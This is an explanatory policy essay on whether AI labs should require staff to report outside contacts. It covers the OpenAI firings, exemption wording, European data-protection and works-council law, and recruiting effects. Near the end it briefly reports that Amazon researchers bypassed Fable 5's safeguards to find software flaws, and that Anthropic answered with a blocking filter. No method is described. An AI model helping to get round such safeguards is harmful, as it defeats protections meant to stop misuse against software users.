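Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but did not publicly explain what each researcher had done.

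Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems easy to monitor, and the researchers wrote in their letter that he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The researchers also wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

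Constantin adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety group Redwood Research. The three say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Disappearing messages make their claim harder to check, but many people use them for ordinary privacy.

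This was not a contact-reporting case, since OpenAI has not publicly accused the researchers of failing to report anyone or of dealing with a foreign government. The dismissals came before the arrest of Alfozan, the engineer accused of planting a recorder, although Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) presents them as following it. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that on October 9, the day of his arrest, OpenAI said it had parted ways with the three "last week".

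The case still matters for contact reporting because employees would have to trust the lab with accounts of their conversations. METR and Redwood were not obviously suspicious contacts. Representative Casar's office notes that OpenAI had pointed Congress to both groups' assessments of the breach. If the researchers' account is right, even work with an approved evaluator can get someone fired. If OpenAI's account is right, it may have had good reason to dismiss them, but other employees still can't tell from its public statements which conversations would get them fired. Either way, a researcher could reasonably worry that a contact report would later be used as evidence against her.

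Supporters of a reporting duty, however, can argue that if Korbak had filed a report after each conversation with METR and nobody had objected, OpenAI would have found it harder to complain about those conversations later. Written reports can protect an employee from a manager who changes his mind. But this would work only if the lab had to answer reports promptly, and an employee who was criticizing the lab to an evaluator would be reluctant to file them.

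### Drafting an exemption

A lab could start with one sentence:

> You do not have to report contact with officials, lawmakers, lawyers, unions, journalists or safety evaluators.

This exemption fails once the lab learns about an unreported contact and asks the employee to explain it. Suppose a colleague sees a researcher having coffee with a stranger who is asking about model testing. If the stranger works for the attorney general, the researcher can defend herself only by saying so, which the exemption was meant to spare her. If she declined to answer, the lab could infer nearly as much, since an employee who had merely forgotten to report a contact would say so.

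The sentence would also help a spy. Chinese hackers have already impersonated a former White House official to reach AI policy experts. An impostor could tell an engineer that he works for a Senate committee and that her employer has no right to hear about their conversation. A real Senate investigator might well say the same thing. The engineer would take a legal risk too, because whistleblower laws that protect disclosures to a government agency may not protect a disclosure to someone pretending to work for one.

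The government rewards some whistleblowers, so an offer of money does not reliably identify an impostor. Bullock and Arnold report that the SEC has awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 people since 2012. But the SEC pays only after a successful case, so an "investigator" who offers $800 for a memo is almost certainly a fraud.

A better exemption would deal with both problems:

> You do not have to report contact with a government official, a lawmaker's office, your lawyer or a union. You do not have to report a journalist or safety evaluator unless they offer you money for secrets or ask for model weights, passwords or keys. Before sharing anything confidential, call the person's organization on a number you found yourself. If nobody there knows the person, tell the company's outside recipient. The company will not ask you why you did not report a contact. The company's other rules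 on trade secrets still apply, except where the law protects your disclosure.

The table applies this wording to six contacts.

| Contact | Must the employee report it? | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| State investigator who asks who holds the keys | No | She may not check that he is real |
| Supposed congressional aide unknown to the office he names | Yes | She learns this only if she calls |
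| Hacker using a real official's email account | Yes, if the official denies writing | A call that confirms only the official's name would not expose the hacker |
| Journalist who asks whether the lab skipped safety tests | No | A real journalist can also work for an intelligence service |
| Journalist who offers $2,000 for a password | Yes | Few skilled spies would be so direct |
| METR evaluator who asks for unreleased test results | No | The lab could still punish her for sharing them |

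The exemption for evaluators is the hardest to define, because anyone can claim to evaluate AI safety. A lab could publish a list of approved groups, but the lab might leave out its critics. It could instead exempt any established research organization and use the phone call to identify impostors.

The drawback of promising not to ask questions is that the lab could no longer suspend someone's access only for hiding a contact. It could still investigate copied files or a payment from a foreign company. But if its only evidence were a photograph of an engineer at dinner with a stranger, it could not require her to explain the dinner.

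### An independent recipient

A lab could recover some of that power by having someone outside the company, such as a retired judge or a small nonprofit, ask the question and receive employees' reports. The recipient's contract would forbid it to give the lab employees' names without their consent, except in narrowly defined emergencies. It would pass on the name and methods of a fake recruiter but not the name of the employee he approached. It could also help employees check whether an official was real.

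When the lab discovered an unreported contact, the employee would explain it to the recipient, who would tell the lab only whether the employee had knowingly hidden an attempt to obtain secrets. The recipient would have to give the same answer for an exempt contact as for an innocent mistake. Suppose the lab refers 40 unreported contacts in a year, of which 10 are exempt, 28 are innocent mistakes and two are attempts to obtain secrets that employees knowingly hid. If the recipient identified the 10 as exempt, the lab would know which employees had spoken to officials, reporters or other protected contacts. If the recipient gave the same answer for all 38 harmless cases, the lab would know only that each had about a 26 percent chance of being exempt.

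SB 53 already requires large labs to run an anonymous internal process through which covered employees can report dangers, with monthly updates to the person who reported. OpenAI also pointed to an anonymous integrity hotline in 2024, according to Axios. Both channels keep reports within the company. The 2024 open letter, reprinted in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, called for an anonymous way to raise concerns about AI risks with the board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise. The same organization could also receive contact reports.

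The recipient's independence from the lab would be difficult to secure, because the lab would pay the recipient and could replace one it found unhelpful. If the recipient were the lab's own lawyer, the lawyer would owe loyalty to the lab, not to the employee. A court could also order the recipient to hand over its files, so the recipient should delete names as soon as it no longer needs them.

An outside recipient would know less about the lab's research and might not recognize a question that points to a secret project. But a recipient that served several labs could connect approaches that each lab had seen only once. An outside recipient would need staff on call at all hours and authority to have the lab suspend someone's access immediately, because a thief could copy the model weights while the recipient was still deciding whether a contact was exempt.

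## Limits in European data protection law

A lab with a reporting rule that suits California would have to rewrite it for staff in Europe. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Meta opened an AI research lab in Paris in 2015. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal information that a company handles in running an EU office, even if the company is American. It protects both the employee and the outside contact, who never agreed to appear in the lab's files. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

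Suppose a woman who does research in a lab's Munich office files this report:

> After my talk in Vienna, Peter Novak, who said he works for a consultancy in Prague, offered me €3,000 to explain how we filter our training data. He said he knows my partner, Julia, from church.

The report holds information about three people, and the lab needs a legal justification for keeping each piece of it.

### Why consent usually fails

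Article 6 of the GDPR lists six lawful bases for handling personal information. One is consent, but an employee must be able to refuse it freely, and European regulators doubt that most people can refuse their employer. The researcher could also withdraw her consent at any time, and she can't consent for Novak or Julia.

A legal duty to collect the information would be another basis, but the duty must come from EU or member state law, so a lab could not rely on SEAD 3 or a White House memorandum.

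The lab would therefore have to rely on its "legitimate interests". It must have a genuine and lawful interest, the information must be necessary for that interest, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. Novak's details should meet these conditions. The lab has an obvious interest in protecting its methods and can't investigate the offer without knowing who made it. Novak offered money for the lab's secrets, so he can expect the lab to hear about it.

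A list of the researcher's foreign friends would be much harder to justify. The lab would have to explain why it needs their names when it could instead limit her access or require a second person's approval. As with a California privacy claim, the lab's argument would be strongest for the few engineers who can copy the weights.

The lab must also state its purpose for collecting reports in advance and collect no more data than that purpose requires. If it collects reports to investigate approaches, a manager can't use them in a performance review. The table shows how these limits apply to the Munich report.

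| Detail | Does the lab need it? | What the lab should do |
|---|---|---|
| Novak's name, firm and offer | Yes, to investigate and warn colleagues | Keep it while the inquiry is open |
| The researcher's name | Yes, to ask her questions | Show it only to the investigators |
| Julia's name | Probably not | Replace it with "someone close to her" |
| The church | No | Delete it |

A security officer might want to keep Julia's name, because Novak may have found the researcher through her. The officer could ask the researcher about that and record the answer only if it mattered.

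### How a partner's name becomes sensitive data

Article 9 generally forbids companies from processing information revealing someone's ethnic origin, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation, among other things. The reference to church plainly raises this problem. Julia's name does too, because of the Court of Justice of the European Union's 2022 judgment in *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20).

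Lithuanian law required the heads of organizations that received public money to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published most of each declaration online. The head of one such organization challenged the commission's finding that he had failed to file a declaration. The EU Court of Justice ruled that publishing the names of partners, relatives and acquaintances went beyond what was strictly necessary to prevent corruption. It also ruled that a partner's name can indirectly reveal a person's sexual orientation, so publishing it counts as processing sensitive data.

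By the same reasoning, Julia's name reveals something about the researcher's sexual orientation. A list of relatives in Lhasa could reveal that an employee is Tibetan, and a friend's job with an exiled opposition party could reveal the friend's politics. The court also warned that combining such information can produce a particularly detailed picture of someone's private life.

The case concerned publication to the whole world, and the court described a duty to declare interests to a commission that checks them as considerably less intrusive. It also accepted that asking about a partner's activities may be appropriate. But a lab's private list of partners would probably still be sensitive data, because the court's ruling on that point depended on what a name can reveal, not on how many people see it, and the GDPR counts collecting information as processing it. The Lithuanian officials also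 filed their declarations under a statute, while a lab could rely only on its handbook.

Article 9 of the GDPR makes no exception for legitimate interests. It does make one for explicit consent, but an employee would find that as hard to refuse as ordinary consent. The exceptions for employment duties and substantial public interest need a basis in European or national law, although a collective agreement can sometimes suffice for employment duties. A lab could therefore establish legitimate interests as its legal basis and still have no lawful way to keep a list of employees' partners.

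Even a report about a stranger can cause legal problems if the form has a large free-text box, because staff may enter sensitive data. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice held that when a company collects ordinary and sensitive data together and can't separate them, the ban on processing sensitive data applies to the whole set. A lab should tell staff what to leave out, and it should remove anything sensitive as soon as a report arrives.

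### What the lab must tell Novak and Julia

Under Article 14, a company that gets information about a person from someone else must normally tell that person within a month what it holds, why it holds it, and where it got it. Telling Novak at once would warn him that the researcher had reported him. The lab could delay under an exception for notices that would seriously impair the purpose of the processing, but it should record its reasons and tell him later if the danger passes.

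The exception is hard to apply to relatives and friends, since most of them are not under investigation. If 200 employees in Europe each listed eight foreign relatives and friends, the lab would have to notify up to 1,600 people. Some notices could do harm. A letter telling a researcher's mother in Chengdu that an American AI lab keeps a file on her might draw the attention of Chinese officials, which the reporting rule was meant to detect.

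Before collecting any reports, the lab would probably have to write an impact assessment describing the risks to the people concerned and how it will reduce them. Regulators expect one when data collection combines features such as sensitive data and people in a weak position, which they consider employees to be. If the lab found a high risk that it could not reduce, it would have to consult the regulator before starting.

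As under California law, the lab may keep names only as long as necessary, and the researcher, Novak and Julia could each ask for a copy of the information it holds about them. If Novak asked, the lab could withhold details that would identify the researcher, though he might still guess who she was from the date and place.

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, but the EU had not enacted them by late October 2026. The member states agreed on their position on October 21, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The next day, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that final negotiations could not start until the European Parliament had agreed on its own position.

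The member states rejected a proposed change that would have narrowed the definition of personal data, which might have made it easier to share reports after removing the names. The package could still affect employees in other ways. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) describes a European Trade Union Institute study that concluded the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data rights. The institute does research for the trade union movement, so its concern is unsurprising, but employees do use access requests to find out what their employers know about them.

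### Works councils and national employment rules

Article 88 of the GDPR lets each country add more specific rules for employees' data, by law or through collective agreements. A lab therefore can't assume that a reporting rule approved in Ireland will be lawful in Germany. In France, for example, an employer generally has to consult the elected staff committee before introducing staff monitoring, but doesn't need the committee's consent.

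In Germany, staff in a workplace with at least five permanent employees can elect a works council. The employer needs the council's agreement for rules on how employees behave at work, for personnel questionnaires, and for software that can monitor staff. A standard contact-reporting form would probably need that agreement on at least one of these grounds. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides.

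German courts have applied these rules to American companies. In 2005 a labor appeals court in Düsseldorf rejected Wal-Mart's restrictions on romantic relationships between employees, and held that the works council had a say over the company's hotline for reporting misconduct. In 2008 Germany's Federal Labor Court ruled that Honeywell's works council had a say over parts of the company's code of conduct, including a procedure for reporting violations. Neither case concerned espionage, but a lab that imposed its American reporting rule on a German office without involving the works council would be making much the same mistake.

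If a lab skipped this step, the works council could ask a court to stop it from using the rule. Employees could also argue that they didn't have to obey the rule, so the lab would struggle to dismiss anyone for failing to report. Unlike California, Germany requires a justified reason to dismiss most employees once they have worked somewhere for six months.

A works council could help a lab write a better rule on approaches, but an agreement with the council can't make an unlawful rule lawful or waive Julia's rights. The Court of Justice ruled in December 2024 that such agreements must comply with the GDPR's general requirements and that national courts can check whether they do.

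### Sending the report to the United States

The security team that can interpret a reported contact may work in San Francisco, but the GDPR restricts sending personal information to the United States, even within one corporate group. The simplest way to allow these transfers is the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, a 2023 arrangement under which US companies promise to meet certain privacy standards. The parent company would have to join it and state that its membership covers employee data.

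The framework is still in force but may not last. The Court of Justice struck down both of its predecessors. In June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the US Supreme Court ruled that the president could remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that enforces the companies' promises, without cause. *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, by the privacy group noyb, argues that the framework has collapsed because the European Commission's decision approving it relies on the agency's independence 259 times.

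In November, Duball (2026) reported in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* that officials on both sides expected the ruling to have no practical effect. But Europe's data protection regulators had asked the Commission in July to review the framework, and a separate challenge by a French member of parliament is before the Court of Justice. The officials are also defending their own agreement. Max Schrems, noyb's chair, brought the cases that ended the two previous agreements and is preparing another case. A lab should therefore have a second legal route for data transfers ready.

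The usual alternative is a set of standard contract clauses between the European office and the American parent. A Commission official told the conference that *Slaughter* does not affect these clauses. But a company that uses them must assess whether US law undermines them, so a European judgment against American surveillance safeguards could threaten both routes.

A lab can avoid much of this uncertainty by sending less personal data. A security officer in Munich could tell colleagues in San Francisco that a Prague consultancy is offering money for details of data filtering, and leave out all three people's names. The colleagues could then search their email logs for the firm. They would need Novak's name only if the firm was fake or he had used several firms.

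### Passing the report to the FBI

If the FBI demanded Novak's name from the Munich office, Article 48 would apply. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that foreign courts' and agencies' orders are valid in the EU only if they rest on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) set out how companies should respond to such orders. According to Hunton's *Data Transfers to Third Country Authorities*, under the guidelines a foreign agency's request alone does not justify handing over the data, although the company may have another justification.

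A lab that volunteers a tip needs both a lawful basis for sharing a person's name and a ground for sending it abroad. In the 2023 Meta case, the Court of Justice held that a private company can't generally claim a legitimate interest in collecting data to help the police when such work is unrelated to its business. A lab reporting an attempt to steal its own secrets has a better argument than a social network searching its users' posts, but it should share only what is necessary for the investigation.

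The Munich office would be safer telling the German police or domestic intelligence service, which could decide whether to inform the FBI. This would be slower, and it would work only if the report had not yet reached the parent company, because an American court could order the parent to produce anything it held. The lab might then have to break either American or European law.

### The United Kingdom

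The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since amended it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created "recognised legitimate interests", a list of purposes that Parliament has already accepted as important enough to justify using personal data. According to Freeths' *ICO publishes new guidance on recognised legitimate interests*, a company using data for one of these purposes can skip the balancing test but must still show that the use is necessary and proportionate.

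National security is one of the purposes, and a London lab approached by a suspected foreign agent could try to rely on it. But *National security, public security and defence condition*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, interprets national security as the security of the UK as a whole. A company must intend to use the data only for the purposes this condition covers, and must consider whether a less intrusive method would work. A lab that mainly wants to protect its lead over competitors would not qualify, nor would one that cites only American national security.

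Crime prevention may fit better. In the UK, obtaining trade secrets without authorization for a foreign power has been a crime since 2023, and bribing a private company's employee is also a crime. Under the ICO's *Crime condition*, companies can share information about suspected crimes with the police on their own initiative if the sharing is targeted and proportionate. The guidance gives the example of a shopkeeper who obscures other customers' faces before giving the police a video of a thief. A lab could likewise remove Julia's name before reporting Novak.

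The British rules still protect sensitive data and require an additional legal condition for handling even a suspicion of crime. Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Guidance on Recognized Legitimate Interest Basis* adds that companies must still notify people, who may object. The changes make it easier to collect reports of approaches but do little for a rule on reporting foreign ties. Almost none of an employee's foreign friends will be involved in a crime, and the ICO requires the information to be more than just useful for preventing one.

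### The EU's code of practice for AI

The EU's AI Act also requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to secure them adequately, which could be read as supporting a reporting duty. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused.

The insider-threat section of the code's safety and security chapter, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, calls for background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased model weights or the systems that control that access. It also calls for training on "recognising and reporting insider threats". Elsewhere, the chapter calls for limiting how many people have access to the weights, reviewing their access at least every six months, and periodically testing staff integrity.

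These measures support vetting and access control much more clearly than contact reporting. Training people to report insider threats implies that the company will accept reports, and a lab could reasonably cover outsiders' offers of money in that training. But the chapter's insider-threat measures do not require anyone to report a contact or a relationship. They also focus on model weights, while contact reports do more to protect training methods.

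A lab could cite the code as evidence that it has a serious reason to worry about insiders, which would help with the legitimate-interest test. But the code is voluntary, so it does not oblige the lab to collect information about employees' contacts. The AI Act is binding, but its general duty to secure a model does not specifically require labs to collect that information either.

### Two rules for a European office

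The narrowest useful rule would cover only clear attempts to obtain secrets:

> If an unauthorized person offers you money or makes a threat to get model weights, unpublished training methods, passwords or keys, tell the European security officer who they said they were and what they wanted. Do not name your partner, relatives or friends unless one of them made the offer or threat. If someone threatened a relative, write "a relative". Leave out anyone's religion, politics, health and ethnic background. The officer will delete all names after six months unless an inquiry is still open, and will send names to the United States only if the inquiry cannot continue without them.

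This rule would probably be lawful if the lab also carried out the impact assessment, gave the required notices and, in Germany, reached an agreement with the works council. It would need to exempt contacts that EU whistleblower law protects. The works council might also insist on a lighter penalty than dismissal for a first failure to report.

For the few people who can copy the weights, the lab might also ask whether a partner or close relative works for a foreign government or a rival lab, without asking for a name. The Court of Justice suggested something similar in C-184/20, saying that published declarations could refer simply to a "partner" and describe that person's interests. Even without names, the answers could identify a partner or relative the lab already knows about, so this version would be less certain to survive a legal challenge.

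A rule copied from an American clearance form would almost certainly fail:

> All employees must list every partner, relative and close friend who is not a US citizen, with their nationality and employer, and update the list each year. The company will store the lists in San Francisco and may share them with US authorities.

If a lab applied this rule in Munich, it would cover a German researcher's German husband, her parents and nearly everyone she knows. The lab would collect sensitive data, mostly about people who pose no risk, without a legal exception that allows it. It would also send that data abroad before anyone had done anything suspicious.

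## Effects on recruiting, retention and scientific exchange

A lawful reporting rule could still leave a lab worse off if it drove away the researchers who build its models. Many of these researchers come from abroad, and those who do would have the most to report under a rule on foreign ties.

### How many researchers come from abroad

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, estimates that roughly 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated. CSET's *Voices of Innovation*, published in July 2023, counts 50 researchers from China, 14 from India and 10 from the United Kingdom. It covers researchers who published the most, were cited the most, or had the highest h-index, a score that combines output and citations.

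Most of the researchers CSET counted held university posts when they published, so they are not a sample of lab staff. The 70 percent also includes immigrants who have since become citizens, and probably some Americans with foreign degrees. It therefore doesn't show how many researchers need a visa or have close family abroad.

MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute, studied a different group, people with papers at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences, and assigned each author to the country of their undergraduate degree. Its report *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) found that China's share of these authors worldwide rose from 29 percent in 2019 to 47 percent in 2022. Among those working at US institutions, 38 percent had Chinese degrees in 2022, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Just Security's figure of 38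 percent for all authors at leading conferences in 2024 is hard to reconcile with MacroPolo's 47 percent two years earlier.

Counting researchers by where they earned their degrees can also miss some who grew up abroad. Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* gives the example of Ricky Wang, who worked on OpenAI's video model Sora. He grew up in China and finished high school in Nanjing, but he would count as American because he studied at Berkeley.

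Labs do not publish comparable figures, but news reports give some indication. The 11 researchers Meta named in June 2025 as joining its Superintelligence Lab were all immigrants, and seven were born in China, according to a New York Times report reposted by Low (2025). In April 2026 Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team, called foreign hires a "national strategic asset" and said only half of the world's 300 top AI researchers were American. Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026) relays her remarks from the Washington Post.

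### Evidence from universities

No lab is publicly known to require employees to report contacts, so outsiders can't compare hiring before and after such a rule. The closest evidence is about university scientists during the China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022. In the same period, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, investigated scientists who had not disclosed foreign funding or posts.

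For a 2023 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin who held tenured or tenure-track posts at US universities. Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for more. Yet 89 percent wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology.

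Worried scientists may have been more willing to answer, and Xie and colleagues did not ask scientists of other origins the same questions. They also used the affiliations on more than 200 million papers to trace which scientists moved. They found a steady rise in Chinese-origin scientists returning to China, but it began before the initiative, so the prosecutions can explain only part of it.

Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and colleagues tracked the output of more than 113,000 US life scientists from 2010 to 2021. They compared scientists who had worked with colleagues in China with those who had worked with colleagues in other foreign countries. After the NIH investigations began in 2018, the scientists with collaborators in China became less productive relative to the others. The gap was clearer when the researchers took the papers' impact into account. China's long border closure during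 the pandemic may have widened the gap in 2020 and 2021.

Most Chinese-origin AI researchers working in the United States seem to have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, looked up 100 Chinese-origin researchers who had papers at NeurIPS in 2019 and worked at US institutions that year. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had left for Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. Historically, around 90 percent of Chinese researchers who came for a doctorate stayed long term. With a sample of 100, the true rate could plausibly be between about 79 and 92 percent, so the study shows no clear change from the historical rate.

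Sixty-one percent of the university scientists were thinking about leaving, while 10 percent of the AI researchers went to China. These are different populations, but the contrast suggests that surveys of intentions poorly predict departures. A few departures can still matter a great deal. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, later founded Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models.

More researchers may be choosing not to come to the United States. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, citing The Economist, reports that half of the researchers at NeurIPS in 2025 had started out in China. Nearly 70 percent of those with Chinese undergraduate degrees were still in China, more than double the share in 2019. Better jobs there probably explain much of the change, since Chinese companies now train frontier models. But American labs now have to persuade people who have a good alternative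 at home, and those people are likely to notice a form that asks about their parents.

### Why an employer's form is milder

An investigation could end a scientist's career. Prosecutors could send her to prison, and even if they dropped the charges she might lose her job, as the flood forecaster Sherry Chen did. NIH could threaten a university's funding, which gave the university a strong reason to dismiss a professor rather than defend her. By 2023, more than 100 of the 246 scientists in NIH's cases had lost their jobs, according to the journalist Jeffrey Mervis in *Science*. Many were in trouble for old omissions on forms that their universities had rarely checked.

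A lab can announce its reporting rule in advance, define exactly what the rule covers and promise not to punish employees for contacts they disclose. The harshest penalty it can impose on its own is dismissal, and a dismissed researcher can join another lab. A contact-reporting duty would therefore probably have smaller effects than those found in the university studies.

The government's investigations of scientists may be a better guide to a broad rule on foreign ties. They reached a small share of scientists, whereas a lab with such a rule would question everyone who has family abroad, perhaps every year. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. An applicant with that experience might not believe a lab's promise that her answers will stay with the security team.

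### The two models that foreign staff could not use

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to either of two new models without a license, a much harsher restriction than a reporting duty. Anthropic had released the models, which were built on the same system, three days earlier. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work.

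Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to the German broadcaster DW, The New York Times noted that the order could shut out employees even in allied countries such as Canada and the United Kingdom.

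Many employees were still confused nearly a week later. NDTV's *US order on AI models leaves Anthropic workers confused*, relaying New York Times reporting, says that managers' explanations changed several times and that one worker asked, "Does anyone know what to believe?" The worry spread to rivals. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), citing The Information, says that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff the company had argued to the government that leading in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere.

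The department withdrew the order on June 30. Its letter ended the license requirement for foreign staff in the United States too (quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Access returned the next day.

A foreign researcher at Anthropic could do nothing to regain her access during those 18 days because the ban depended on her citizenship. Whether a spy had approached her, and whether she had reported him, made no difference. The ban would not have applied to an American colleague, even one who was secretly selling methods. A reporting duty lets people keep working and can cover both citizens and foreigners. The table compares the ban and a reporting duty with the measures that university scientists faced.

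| Measure | What a researcher can lose | How she can avoid the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution | Her freedom, savings and career | Persuade prosecutors or a court |
| Grant investigation | Her grants and often her job | Disclose every foreign post and grant |
| Access ban by nationality | Work on the banned models | Obtain a license or citizenship |
| Contact-reporting duty | Her access or her job | File the report |

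The last row holds only if the lab treats honest reports fairly. If it routinely suspended everyone who reported a relative in China, its reporting rule would eventually have much the same effect as the ban.

### Whether reporting could prevent the next ban

Supporters of vetting argue that officials worried about foreign staff will exclude them if they see no other way to reduce the risk. Just Security makes this case for vetting based on access, and warns that excluding foreign staff would push the best researchers toward foreign competitors. A reporting duty could strengthen such a scheme by showing the lab who approaches employees after they have been vetted. A lab with both could explain to officials how it protects its model weights without removing anyone because of their nationality.

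The June episode gives this argument little support. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic responded by training a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. It also promised the government earlier access for testing, faster warnings and joint research. Neither the reported cause nor the remedies concerned the company's staff, so even a perfect contact-reporting scheme would probably have made no difference.

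Labs also face pressure over whom they employ. In March 2026 the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, wrote in court papers that Anthropic's reliance on employees with ties to China was one of the department's concerns about the company. After the arrest of Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI, the investor Shaun Maguire and the weapons maker Palmer Luckey repeated their argument that the industry should focus on hiring US citizens. Employees discussed on the company's messaging system whether the administration might now press OpenAI not to hire foreign nationals. A lab could better answer that demand if it could describe a working system for detecting suspicious approaches to its staff.

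But officials would have to believe that the reporting system worked. A lab can check few of the reports it receives, and it would learn nothing from insiders who stayed silent. An official who already distrusted foreign staff could dismiss reporting as an honor system. Government help with vetting would be more persuasive, since officials tend to trust checks they carry out themselves.

Reports could also be used against the people who filed them. If a lab told Congress that 40 Chinese-born employees had reported threats to their families in a year, one senator might conclude that reporting protected loyal staff, while another might conclude that the lab should not employ them. A lab could reduce this risk by telling the government how recruiters operate and how many approaches it has seen, without breaking the numbers down by birthplace.

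### What a lab might lose and what its staff might gain

A rule on foreign ties should deter more foreign-born researchers than a rule limited to suspicious approaches, because the rule on ties would require them to answer questions about their families. As a hypothetical example, suppose a lab would normally hire 120 foreign-born researchers a year. If the rule on ties led one in 20 of them to decline, the lab would lose six. If the narrower rule led one in 100 to decline, it would lose about one. The real rates could be higher or lower.

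A reporting rule may harm a lab more by driving out current employees than by deterring applicants. A researcher who resigns over a questionnaire still knows the lab's training methods. If she joins a foreign company, the rule will have helped cause the kind of loss it was meant to prevent.

Employees who stay might talk to fewer people. In the conference example, a nationality rule required 35 reports and a conduct rule only one. At ten minutes each, 35 reports would take nearly six hours, and a researcher could avoid most of that by skipping the conference or talking only to people she took to be American. The burden would also fall on non-immigrants. CSET found international collaboration rates of 50 percent among foreign-born or foreign-educated researchers and 38 percent among the others, and both groups worked most often with colleagues in China.

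Labs already limit what their staff publish, so they have less open collaboration to lose than universities do. But they would still lose information about their competitors if a reporting rule discouraged staff from talking to foreign researchers. The Hoover Institution (2026) studied the 356 researchers credited on seven papers by the Chinese lab DeepSeek and found that more than half had never held an affiliation outside China. American researchers can't get to know most of them as classmates or colleagues in the United States, which makes conversations at conferences more valuable.

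A reporting duty could also help foreign-born staff. According to Boing Boing, the FBI has told Silicon Valley firms that foreign autocracies coerce employees more often than they persuade them. If that is right, employees with family under such governments have the most to gain from a lab that will listen, keep paying them and find them a lawyer. A dated report could also protect an engineer if managers start asking who else has been in touch with foreign officials after an arrest like Alfozan's, because she could show that she had already told the lab.

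Most of the protection employees get from a reporting rule comes from reporting approaches and threats. An employee whose brother is in danger needs someone to tell, but she gains little from having listed him on a foreign-contact form two years earlier. A rule limited to approaches and threats therefore keeps most of the protection while giving applicants much less reason to take jobs elsewhere.

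### One lab alone or all labs together

If only one lab required reporting, the six researchers it lost would go mainly to competitors. Visas permitting, they could do similar work for a nearby company with no such rule, without having to move. Their departure would hurt the lab, but the United States would lose almost nothing, so each lab has a reason to wait for another to adopt the rule first.

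Suppose six researchers would leave a lab that adopted a reporting rule on its own. If every frontier lab in the country adopted the same rule, they could avoid it only by moving to a university, another industry or a foreign company, and perhaps five would decide that a form was not worth leaving over. The lab would lose one researcher instead of six, but the country might lose that person too. A common rule is therefore better for each lab than acting alone, but a badly drafted one would do more harm to the country.

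A reporting requirement shared across labs would also remove an advantage for spies. If only one lab trained its staff to report approaches, a foreign service could concentrate on the others, which use many similar methods. Gekker and colleagues argue more broadly that no single company can handle the threats labs face from states, and they want public investment in security measures that companies can't justify commercially. A reporting scheme that deters recruits is plausibly one such measure.

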